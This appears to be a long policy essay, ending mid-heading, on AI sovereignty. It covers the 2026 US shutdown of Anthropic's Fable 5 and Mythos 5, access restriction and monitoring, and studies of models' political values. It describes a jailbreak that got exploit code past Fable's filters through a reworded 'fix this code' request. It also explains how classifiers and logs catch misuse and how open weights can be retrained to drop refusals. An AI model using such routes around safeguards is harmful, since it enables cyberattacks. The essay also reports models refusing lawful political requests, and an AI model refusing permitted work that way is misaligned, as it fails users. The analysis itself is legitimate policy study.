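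Building AGI looks much more feasible for a region that is willing to do it later than the leaders. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months. If that continues, a $1.5 billion training run would cost about $190 million two years later, which Europe, South Korea or a Gulf state could afford. They would still need imported chips and skilled engineers, but they could learn from published research and from the leading models' answers. On this forecast, if an American company built AGI in 2028, several other regions might build something similar by 2030 or soon after.

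That forecast could fail if the United States refused to sell the chips, or if the first AGI sped up research so much that a system two years behind was of little strategic use. A late system could still run hospitals and public services well. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford quoted by Nolan, argues that Europe should build smaller, more efficient models, and doubts that closing a gap of a few percentage points is worth an all-out race. This is good advice for most civilian uses, but less so for cyber defence, where small advantages matter more.

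Countries could also share the cost. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, has proposed pooling computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Such a group would have more money and researchers than any member alone, though it would have to agree on who could use the model and who could switch it off. Adding South Korea and the Netherlands would give it bargaining power. South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The group still could not make a leading AI chip by itself, but the United States would have more to lose by cutting it off.

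## Who gains and who loses when access to AI is restricted and its use is monitored?

Countries that cannot train a leading AI model depend on someone else's decision about who may use one. The decision is hard because the same ability can do good or harm. For example, a model that finds security flaws can help a hospital repair its systems or help a criminal break into them. Developers and governments can let fewer people use a model, monitor those who do, or both. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, and within hours no customer anywhere could use them.

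### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. The company called it too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. This programme, Project Glasswing, had grown to 150 organisations by early June, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*.

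On 9 June Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share the same underlying model. It released Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a few Glasswing partners. It released Fable 5 to the public, with filters meant to block dangerous cybersecurity work.

Two days later, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's filters. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, one of its cloud suppliers and a competitor. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to Anthropic, they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down.

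Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including people inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A customer's payment card and internet address suggest location but don't prove citizenship. A check based on them would mistake a French engineer in Boston for an American, and would also treat an American on holiday in Lyon as foreign. Even a check that was right 99.9 per cent of the time would misjudge 100,000 people out of 100 million, and each foreigner it let through could be a violation. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone,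 though its older models kept working.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted this result and used export law because they had no direct power to recall a model from Americans. That is an inference about motive, but it fits with officials' earlier request that Anthropic withdraw the models altogether.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The Commerce Department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, disclose malicious use and work with the government on how it releases future models. The department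 kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

### How dangerous was the flaw?

David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reports that a senior official told Politico the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours". Semafor reported a suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. But Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, notes that the evidence for this was unclear and that, according to Anthropic, officials never raised it with the company.

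Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor. The researchers had asked Fable to review software with known and planted vulnerabilities for security problems, and it refused. When they then asked it to "fix this code", it did, according to CEPA, a policy institute in Washington. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic repeated the test on other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

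If those results are right, attackers could get elsewhere whatever the shutdown denied them. Defenders lost a useful tool, and more than 100 security researchers objected publicly. Fable's filters kept the public from using the full abilities of Mythos, and the government's better argument is that a simple way past one filter was a reason to worry about the others. One official told Axios that the model should stay offline until the government had strengthened its own defences. That could justify a delay even if the reported flaw was trivial. But officials had known about the launch in advance and, according to a source close to Anthropic, had not objected.

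In *Who pulls the plug* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya accuses Anthropic of contradicting itself by advertising its model as uniquely dangerous and then calling the jailbreak harmless. The two claims could both be true if the filters that still worked blocked the dangerous abilities. The firm has a stronger argument when it asks why Anthropic released the model to the public at all, since the company itself said that no safeguard was likely to be perfect.

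Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and passes them to an older model, so the dispute in Washington left programmers in every country with a slightly worse product.

### Was the order legal?

Lawyers at first had to guess which legal power the order relied on. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) gave the department's authority over technology for weapons of mass destruction as the probable basis. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and it showed that Lutnick had instead cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

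Neither fits easily. The second ground concerns particular countries, but the order covered a nurse in Toronto as well as a spy in Moscow. It is also doubtful whether using a model remotely counts as an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that the government might control:

- **Weights** are the easiest to treat as exports, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect the company's foreign employees and almost no customers.
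- **Outputs** could count as controlled technology if they contained, for example, information needed to build a regulated weapon.
- **Access** to the running model is the hardest to fit into the law, and it is what the order restricted.

The Commerce Department told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the law did not already cover it. The government could argue that remote access to a model is still an export because a rival can copy some of the model's abilities by collecting its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the rules do not treat showing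 a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the program's source code.

An American legal-technology company with employees in Canada sued but dropped the case after access returned, so no court ruled on the order. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. He added that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they avoid voluntary testing, S&P Global (2026) reports. The threat may therefore work even if its legal basis is weak, since a company would have to lose weeks of sales to find out whether it is legal.

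### How other countries and their companies reacted

Foreign politicians were more interested in how quickly they had lost access than in the jailbreak. In France, the former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that if others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. President Macron promoted a joint French and Indian effort. In the European Parliament, the French member Christophe Grudler said the United States had a "kill-switch" over essential technology, and the Dutch member Bart Groothuis called for European models with open weights. The British MP Al Carns said British hospitals had been piloting the model. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that Canada would be making a mistake if it didn't find other suppliers.

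Most of this was talk, but France cited the shutdown when it announced that it would replace the American data company Palantir with a domestic supplier. The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government, warned in *Dependence Day?* (2026) that running American models in France might help in negotiations but would not prevent another shutdown.

Buyers could act faster than governments. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the software company Corridor, told The Verge that firms were rushing to sign backup contracts for open-weight models from outside the United States. Mishcon de Reya advised clients to plan for losing a model with 48 hours' notice or less, and to read their contracts, since most let the supplier suspend service to comply with the law. A backup contract costs far less than a national model and would have protected most customers in June.

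### Did the shutdown drive users to Chinese models?

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that when Washington cuts off access overnight, foreign buyers learn that depending on American AI is itself a risk. The easiest alternatives to obtain are Chinese open-weight models. Within days of the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released one, GLM-5.2, and advertised that anyone could run it anywhere. Z.ai must have trained the model before the order, so only the timing of the release and the advertising could have been a response.

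The most detailed figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. The table groups the weekly shares of tokens reported in *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an informal study of the shutdown.

| Share of OpenRouter traffic | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
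| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Four other Chinese developers | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |

The study concludes that Z.ai took Anthropic's customers. But the five Chinese developers' combined share fell slightly, from 67.6 to 65.8 per cent, so Z.ai may have taken share mostly from other Chinese companies. The zeros given for Z.ai's starting share also look wrong, because the study's daily figures imply that it was between 1 and 2 per cent.

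Data on American companies give Graylin and Rosenwasser more support. Quartz (2026) reports that these companies sent between 30 and 46 per cent of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models each week from early February until the start of July. Fortune (2026) reports a share of 57 per cent for one week later that month. Price could explain this increase as well as fear could. A million tokens of output cost $50 from Fable and $4.40 from GLM-5.2. Moonshot also released its much stronger Kimi K3 in July, at $15 per million output tokens.

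OpenRouter's customers are not typical, since they chose a service that makes switching easy, and its figures exclude anyone who buys directly from a developer. Broader data from the payments company Ramp show that the proportion of its AI-buying customers paying for platforms that host open models rose from 4.5 per cent in January to 6.1 per cent in July, while Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated spending, according to Fortune (2026). Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that by late November Chinese models had led OpenRouter for 30 weeks in a row. That run began around the start of May, before Fable existed.

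The move to Chinese models therefore began before the order, probably mainly because of their low prices. The order gave companies another reason to keep a second supplier, but this effect would appear in contracts before it appeared in traffic. A longer ban might have had a much larger effect.

Unrestricted access can help Chinese developers too. Fortune (2026) reports that in July the Trump administration accused Moonshot of covertly using Fable's answers to build K3. Beijing calls such accusations groundless. If the accusation is true, restricting Fable would have sent some customers to Chinese rivals but also made those rivals' next models worse.

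### Four ways to restrict access

Most restrictions are less drastic than an overnight shutdown. The table compares four common forms of release, from the tightest to the loosest.

| Form of access | Who loses out | What misuse it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selected partners | Everyone else, including most small companies and foreign defenders | Most outside misuse, unless a partner's employee abuses the model or someone steals the weights |
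| Verified users | People without accepted documents, in excluded countries, or with good reasons to stay anonymous | Anonymous abuse, and banned users who open new accounts |
| Staged release | Later groups, for a few weeks or months | Attacks during the defenders' head start |
| Open weights | Nobody who can afford the chips | Very little after publication |

Project Glasswing gives only selected partners access to its model, but some of the benefits reach outsiders. If a partner finds a flaw in a widely used web browser, everyone who installs the fix is safer. But a hospital in Portugal with its own booking software gets no such help with that software until someone lets it use the model. The advantage of having access is temporary. Anthropic suggested in April that similar models would be widely available within 18 months, and CEPA expects Chinese models to match Fable within months.

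Whoever chooses the partners can favour some companies over their competitors. Anthropic chose the first partners, but in June the government had to approve the list, starting with US organisations. At the end of the month Anthropic was still negotiating to restore access for its foreign partners. A European power company could have met every technical requirement and still been refused because of its location.

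Identity verification widens access. Since 2025, OpenAI has required some business customers to show government identification before they can use certain models through its programming interface. If Anthropic had known its customers' nationalities in June, it could have kept serving Americans. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, now advises companies to consider whether they need such checks. These checks would make things worse for foreigners. The June order caused problems for the US government partly because it hurt American customers, and a ban that affected only foreigners would have had fewer opponents in Washington. Identity checks also cannot show what a customer intends to do.

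A staged release starts with a small group and then widens. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, publishing larger versions of the model over nine months. It did so again in June 2026 with GPT-5.6. It showed the model to the government and, at the government's request, released it first to a few trusted partners. The delay is useful only if defenders can repair their systems before it ends. If a bank needs 90 days to install and test a repair, a 30-day head start will leave it exposed for 60 days.

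Publishing a model's weights excludes fewer people than any other form of release. It lets researchers examine the model without the developer's permission, and it protects foreign users from suddenly losing access to it. The French council suspects that large companies exaggerate the dangers of open models to protect their revenue. The companies have that motive, but it doesn't show that the dangers are small.

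### What the provider, the cloud and the state can see

A developer that lets many people use its model has to watch for the few who mean harm. It can do this best when the model runs on its own servers, because it can read both the request and the answer. Fable's main protection is a set of small AI models called classifiers, which check conversations as they happen and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block some requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who fooled them slightly would still get nothing useful.

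Because attacks are rare, most of a classifier's alarms can be false even when it is accurate. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day and 1,000 of them are attacks. A classifier that blocks 99 per cent of attacks and 1 per cent of innocent requests would block 990 attacks and about a million innocent requests. Only about one blocked request in a thousand would come from an attacker, so a provider cannot treat every alarm as proof of bad intent.

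Logs help separate legitimate use from malicious use. One question about a company's email system is normal, but if the same account asks about the company's passwords the next day and its backups the day after, it may be planning an attack. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable so that it can find such patterns, and admits in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the policy has real downsides with customers. Law firms and hospitals have good reasons not to want a month of their conversations on another company's servers. The records are also valuable to spies, as Salt Typhoon's theft of telephone records showed.

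When a customer rents chips to run its own software, the cloud company knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, but normally not what they are calculating. It can check identities, much as banks do, and ask about unusually large orders. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report large training runs, but it left office without finalising the rule. Such checks could expose a sanctioned company training a powerful model, but they are weaker against front companies and almost useless against someone who needs only a few chips.

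A state can monitor computing power from even further away by tracking chip exports, requiring companies to report large data centres, and studying satellite photographs and electricity use. Epoch AI studied Huawei's Horinger site from outside, but could estimate its capacity only roughly and could not tell what the chips were being used for. This kind of monitoring can help a government judge whether a rival could train a frontier model, but it will not catch a gang using an existing model to write malware.

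| Who is watching | What they see | What they can catch | What they miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | Requests, answers and accounts | Individual misuse and suspicious patterns | Use of other companies' models, and of copies running elsewhere |
| Cloud company | Customers' identities, payments and chip use | Large training runs by barred customers | Small jobs, front companies and private data centres |
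| State | Chip sales, power use and large buildings | Preparations for frontier training | What an existing model is doing |

### Why open weights escape the provider's logs

Requests to Fable go to servers that Anthropic controls or rents, where they are screened by the classifiers and recorded. Someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't send requests to its developer, so the developer can't read them, close the user's account or install a better filter. The user can also train the model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

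Checks by cloud companies would rarely help, because even a model as large as Kimi K3 can run on a few dozen chips, and a criminal who rented that many would look much like any small business. A group with enough money could buy the chips and avoid the cloud.

Most companies that use open models pay a platform to run them. The platform could keep logs and filter requests, just as Anthropic does, and governments could require this. Such a rule would catch careless criminals but miss the most capable ones, who would run the models privately.

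Monitoring a closed model protects the public mainly while that model is more capable than open ones. If the lead is about seven months, restricting a new ability gives defenders about that long to prepare. That could be valuable in cybersecurity, where they can use the time to repair software. It is less helpful against biological weapons, because the world's population can't be protected as quickly as software can be repaired.

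### One global provider or several regional ones?

A single provider that served the whole world would be better at spotting some kinds of misuse. Suppose it investigates any account that makes ten suspicious requests. If an attacker's account needed to make 24, the provider would investigate it after the tenth. But if the attacker divided the requests equally among three regional providers with the same rule, each would see only eight and none would investigate. The providers could solve this by sharing warnings, as banks do about fraud. However, a Chinese provider might hesitate to tell an American one what its users were doing, and either government might prefer to let its own hackers continue.

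Regional providers have some advantages in detection too. They may understand local languages, slang and law better, and they are less likely to mistake, for example, a lawful political joke in Brazil for a threat. A mistake in one provider's filter would also affect only one region.

The effect on privacy depends on which government a person has most reason to fear. A French patient may prefer a European provider, because American officials would find it harder to obtain the records. A dissident might prefer a foreign provider, because the police at home cannot order it to hand over conversations. Dividing AI by region would protect the patient but endanger the dissident. It would also let each government pressure its own provider to censor answers, while a single global provider would give one government that power over everyone. In either case, keeping fewer records would limit how much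 governments could abuse them, but it would also make misuse of AI harder to detect.

Anthropic said that a single letter from one government forced the June shutdown, in which it recalled a model used by hundreds of millions of people. The damage was limited because its older models and its competitors' models still worked. Under a global monopoly, customers would have had no alternative.

Dividing the service among regional providers makes it less likely that everyone loses access at once, but does not necessarily reduce the average number of people who lose it. Suppose any provider has a 5 per cent chance of a long shutdown in a given year. With one global provider, there is a 5 per cent chance that everyone loses service. With four independent regional providers of equal size, the chance that at least one fails is about 19 per cent, but the chance that all four fail in the same year is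 only about one in 160,000. The average number of people affected is the same in both cases.

The gain depends on the providers being independent. If all four ran the same open-weight model, one newly discovered jailbreak could work against all of them. If they all depended on American chips, a single export order could eventually weaken three of the four. The gain also depends on customers being able to switch providers. A French hospital that could use only its regional provider would be as helpless if that provider were shut down as Fable's customers were in June, so regional systems need agreements that let users switch to a provider in another region in an emergency.

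## Would AI systems built under different governments hold different values?

A model's "values" are the consistent patterns in what it recommends, praises, leaves out and refuses. Models from different countries differ most clearly on subjects their governments care about, so someone who switches to another region's AI system may get different answers. In one recent experiment, a Chinese model gave detailed help with a lawful petition in a Canadian city but refused when the researchers changed the place names to Chinese ones. There is much less evidence that models from different countries differ on everyday morality.

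### Where values enter a model

The first source of different values is the training text. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues) found that 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents in a large public training collection matched state-coordinated media. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 per cent. The researchers then trained Meta's Llama 2 model further on such material. After only 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80 per cent of the time. The experiment probably overstates the effect the same documents would have when mixed into trillions of words, because they were added on their own at the end of training.

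Developers can also exclude text from a model's training data. The Latvian company Tilde filtered out Russian state propaganda when training a model for European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) argues that Russian text on some subjects is one-sided because of "legal suppression of the alternatives", not because Russians agree with one another.

Models also acquire values during post-training, from people's ratings of their answers or from the developer's written principles. This stage can change a model's politics. In *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) moved models to chosen points on the political spectrum by training them on a modest number of politically slanted examples.

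The other two sources lie outside the weights. An operator, the company that runs a service, can put instructions before every conversation, for example telling a newspaper's chatbot not to endorse candidates. It can also filter requests and answers. Russia's GigaChat and YandexGPT appear to give some canned refusals, according to *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), which suggests a filter.

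| Where values enter | How easy it is to change | Does it stay when someone else runs the weights? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training text | Hard to undo fully, though further training can shift the answers | Yes |
| Guidance after training | Fairly easy for anyone with the weights, some skill and suitable examples | Yes, until someone retrains the model |
| Operator instructions | Very easy for the operator | No |
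| Output filters | Easy for the operator | No |

A South Korean company that downloads a Chinese model therefore avoids the Chinese provider's filters but keeps whatever the weights contain. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites tests in which the restrictions in DeepSeek's R1 model persisted across languages and passed to models distilled from it.

A slanted account is harder to train away than a refusal, because the model appears to be answering normally.

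### What governments require

China has the most direct rules. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion or separatism, or that harms the nation's image. China also has a registration system for these services, and *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that 238 passed through it in 2024. Officials continue to check companies after registration. During a campaign from April to July 2025, the developer Baichuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and other companies strengthened their filters.

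A Chinese national standard adds rules about training text. A draft prohibited developers from collecting data from any source in which more than 5 per cent of the material was "illegal and unhealthy", according to AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of the final standard, notes it is unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter parts when Chinese companies compete fiercely.

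The 2023 measures do not cover developers who have not offered a service to the mainland public, according to AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. A Chinese company could therefore train a less restricted model for foreigners. But maintaining a second model costs money, so foreign users may face restrictions that Chinese law does not require for them.

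The US rules cover only what the federal government buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", and that December the White House budget office, OMB, issued instructions titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). They require language models that agencies buy to be truth-seeking, which includes admitting uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* explains that developers must not intentionally build in political judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

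Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reports that the memo does not bind national-security systems and that, according to David Sacks, the order was aimed mainly at diversity, equity and inclusion. Hickok (2026) objects in Lawfare that suppliers may evaluate themselves. The order does not restrict which models companies sell to the public, but a company that wants government contracts and does not want to maintain two models has a reason to apply the government's idea of neutrality to everyone.

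European law does not prescribe a political outlook for models. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess risks, including those to fundamental rights and society. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms and search engines must assess their effects on public debate and elections. National speech laws, such as Germany's ban on Holocaust denial, give developers a reason to block some answers. Restrictions on foreign media can also influence training. Tilde, for example, cites the Latvian media regulator's blocking of Russian state-controlled sites when explaining its own filter.

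### Differences of judgement

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, tested 19 models in late 2024 on 3,991 politically relevant people. They used up to six languages, depending on what each model supported. Each model first described a person, with no hint that the researchers wanted its opinion. In a new conversation, the same model rated how favourable that description was on a five-point scale. The researchers then compared average ratings for people associated with causes such as human rights, free markets or nationalisation.

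Both the models' region of origin and the language of the question affected their answers. American models answering in English were much more favourable towards Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human-rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese were. The Chinese models were more favourable towards Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders, with some exceptions. Because language and country of origin both differ in this comparison, it cannot show how much each contributes.

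Models from the same country also differed clearly. Google's Gemini was more favourable than other American models towards people associated with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok favoured people associated with national sovereignty. In China, Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's model leaned towards central planning. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Alibaba was aiming at an international market and Baidu at a domestic one. Companies' choices can therefore lead to models with different values even under the same government.

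CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* tested the advice models gave in more than 400 foreign-policy crisis scenarios and found that DeepSeek-V3 leaned towards escalation, as other Chinese models had. But an earlier round found notable variation among five American models, one French and one Chinese, so a government choosing an AI adviser would need to test the particular model, not just check where it came from.

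A model's moral and social values are linked even more weakly to its home country. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) reviews studies that gave models the same questionnaires as people in many countries. The models' answers often resembled those of Americans or other Westerners, even when researchers asked in another language. Yet in one study, GPT-4's answers matched Chinese values better than American ones. Models' answers also change when the questions are reworded slightly, and may differ when models can answer freely instead of choosing from a list.

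### Distorted facts

A model can mislead people without refusing to answer or offering an opinion. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones did. The political test used 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

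The underlying rates are less dramatic than that ratio suggests. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. CAISI ran the models from downloaded weights, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not have caused the difference.

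A rival government designed this test, and the commerce secretary used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The test counted only misleading Chinese narratives, so it cannot show whether American models repeat misleading American ones. The test is still good evidence that DeepSeek's weights carry some of Beijing's positions, because independent researchers found similar problems.

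Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, in 100 separate conversations each. DeepSeek's answers in Chinese were completely inaccurate about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. But two of the four Chinese models had error rates of about 8 per cent, within the range of the foreign models.

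Omissions are harder to count than refusals. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek rarely refused outright but often left out or reframed sensitive material, and that its final answers could differ from its earlier reasoning. When they do, the weights contain the information, but a user who reads only the answer doesn't get it. The harm can extend beyond politics. *DeepSeek for healthcare* found that the model gave slanted accounts of the 2002 SARS outbreak and the early handling of COVID-19, which would matter to a health ministry using it to study epidemics.

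### What models refuse

Models from different countries differ most in how often they refuse to answer. In Pan and Xu's test in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek 36 per cent, and the models from outside China between 0 and 2.8 per cent. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that weaker technology was not the main cause. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals.

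*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates political sensitivity from general caution. It uses requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, each written in three versions that differ only in the city names and the word for the government. One version is about China, one about a foreign democracy and one about an invented place. The table gives the share of English requests that four Chinese and four American models refused.

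| Developer's country | Request about China | Request about a foreign democracy | Request about an invented place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| United States | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models also refused requests for help organising people more often than requests for help expressing an opinion, even when the aim was to support the government. Across all three settings, they refused 53.7 per cent of requests to organise support for the government and 23.6 per cent of requests to express support. This resembles Chinese internet censorship, which tolerates some criticism but restricts collective action.

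The American models were also more reluctant when a request concerned China, which complicates the explanation. Perhaps this is because organising a petition there can put the user at risk. Some of the Chinese models' refusals may have the same cause, though their gap of 62 percentage points is much larger than the American models' gap of 23.

Counting only refusals can miss many cases where a model avoids a request without refusing it. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap in refusals between requests about China and those about a foreign country shrank to about 20 points. But the models deflected 23 per cent of the time, for example by directing users to official channels, compared with 2 per cent in English.

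Models built outside China also refuse political questions. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* found that GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when asked in Russian and when asked about people born in Russia. It also found that Gemini's web version, with safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. A refusal can protect a government or reflect a company's attempt to stay out of domestic politics.

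*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 newer models on 50 factually grounded claims critical of China to try to distinguish these motives. Ten of the models complied with requests about these claims almost as often as with harmless requests, a difference of less than 10 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the claims critical of China, at 83 per cent against 70, so its refusals looked like general political caution. The benchmark attributes part of two Chinese labs' lower scores to censorship.

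### Why a model's country is a poor guide to its values

Developers in different countries train their models on much of the same internet text, which increasingly includes other models' answers. DeepSeek has said that some of the web pages it trained on contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, according to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. Training on such answers could make Chinese models sound more American.

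One company's model can also give different political answers in different languages. Waight and colleagues asked commercial models about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. Human raters, who did not know which language each answer came from, judged the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models gave more pro-government answers in the main language of countries with little media freedom, but the local language made little difference for countries with a free press. A single American system could therefore repeat several governments' views, depending on the language of the question.

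The language of a question affects some models' answers more than others'. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that Moonshot's model agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. But *Controlling information in the age of AI*, which tested three Chinese chatbots on about 30 topics, found nearly identical answers in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. The studies used different models and questions, and filters on the chatbots may also have made their answers more uniform.

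Languages do not group neatly by civilisation either. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared what models treated as politically neutral across 16 languages and 14 topics. Two languages that differed on one topic often gave closer results or swapped sides on another, and the languages with similar results came from different cultural groups.

Even a model that matched the majority opinion in its country would misrepresent many people there. Suppose 55 per cent of people in one country support a policy and 45 per cent in another do. If each country's model gives the majority answer, the two models will give opposite answers, although support differs by only ten percentage points. Where the state controls the media, a model's training text may not even reflect what the majority thinks.

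### Do regional systems protect diversity or the government?

One argument for regional systems is the danger of relying on a single provider. If most people wrote their school essays, news articles and legal arguments with one company's model, that company's assumptions could gradually spread through all of them. Making the model neutral would not solve the problem, because people disagree about what neutrality means. Buyl and colleagues therefore see value in having models with different outlooks, much as a democracy benefits from open disagreement between parties. They want regulators to prevent monopolies and require openness about design choices, but warn that governments could abuse neutrality rules. They also think their findings may encourage governments to support local models, especially for languages with little training text.

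A government that controls the local AI system can decide which regional differences it keeps. A regional model might know a country's poetry, food and family customs and still refuse to help its citizens write a petition. People may notice this control less than ordinary censorship. Readers can sometimes see that a post has disappeared, but only the person who asked a question sees the refusal, and someone who receives a plausible false answer may never suspect it. Pan and Xu point out that people who know little about a subject lose the most, because they ask in order to learn.

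Both arguments can be right about the same system, since culture and state ideology affect different answers. Liu and colleagues' method can help distinguish the two influences. If a model handles a request differently only when it concerns the home government, respect for local culture is an unlikely explanation. A cultural preference for avoiding public confrontation, for example, should also affect how the model handles requests about petitions in Canada.

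State funding alone does not determine whether an AI system reflects its government's values. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) notes that state media range from editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC to controlled outlets such as Russia's RT. Public AI models could vary in the same way. Outsiders can check the public training data of Switzerland's Apertus for political slant and change the model if they find any.

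If four regions each allowed only one approved system, the world would have four outlooks but each user would see only one. A region with three competing systems and access to foreign ones would give its people more choice, even if its own models were less distinctive. Regional systems are therefore most likely to protect diversity where several developers compete, people can use foreign models, and outsiders can inspect how the local ones were trained. Without those conditions, they are more likely to entrench the government's view on the subjects it cares about most.

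Governments could still influence a single global system. Waight and colleagues warn that states now have more reason to control their media, because what the media publish can influence foreign companies' models as well as domestic readers. A local developer that knows the country's newspapers could filter out propaganda, if its own government allowed it.

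## What happens to one AI agent that must obey several governments?

Models from different countries already refuse different political requests, and a provider can build a separate version of its product for each country's laws. Separate versions can keep a global service running, because most requests concern only the country the user is in. They help much less with a cross-border agent, since several governments may regulate the same task at once.

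### When can one agent satisfy every law?

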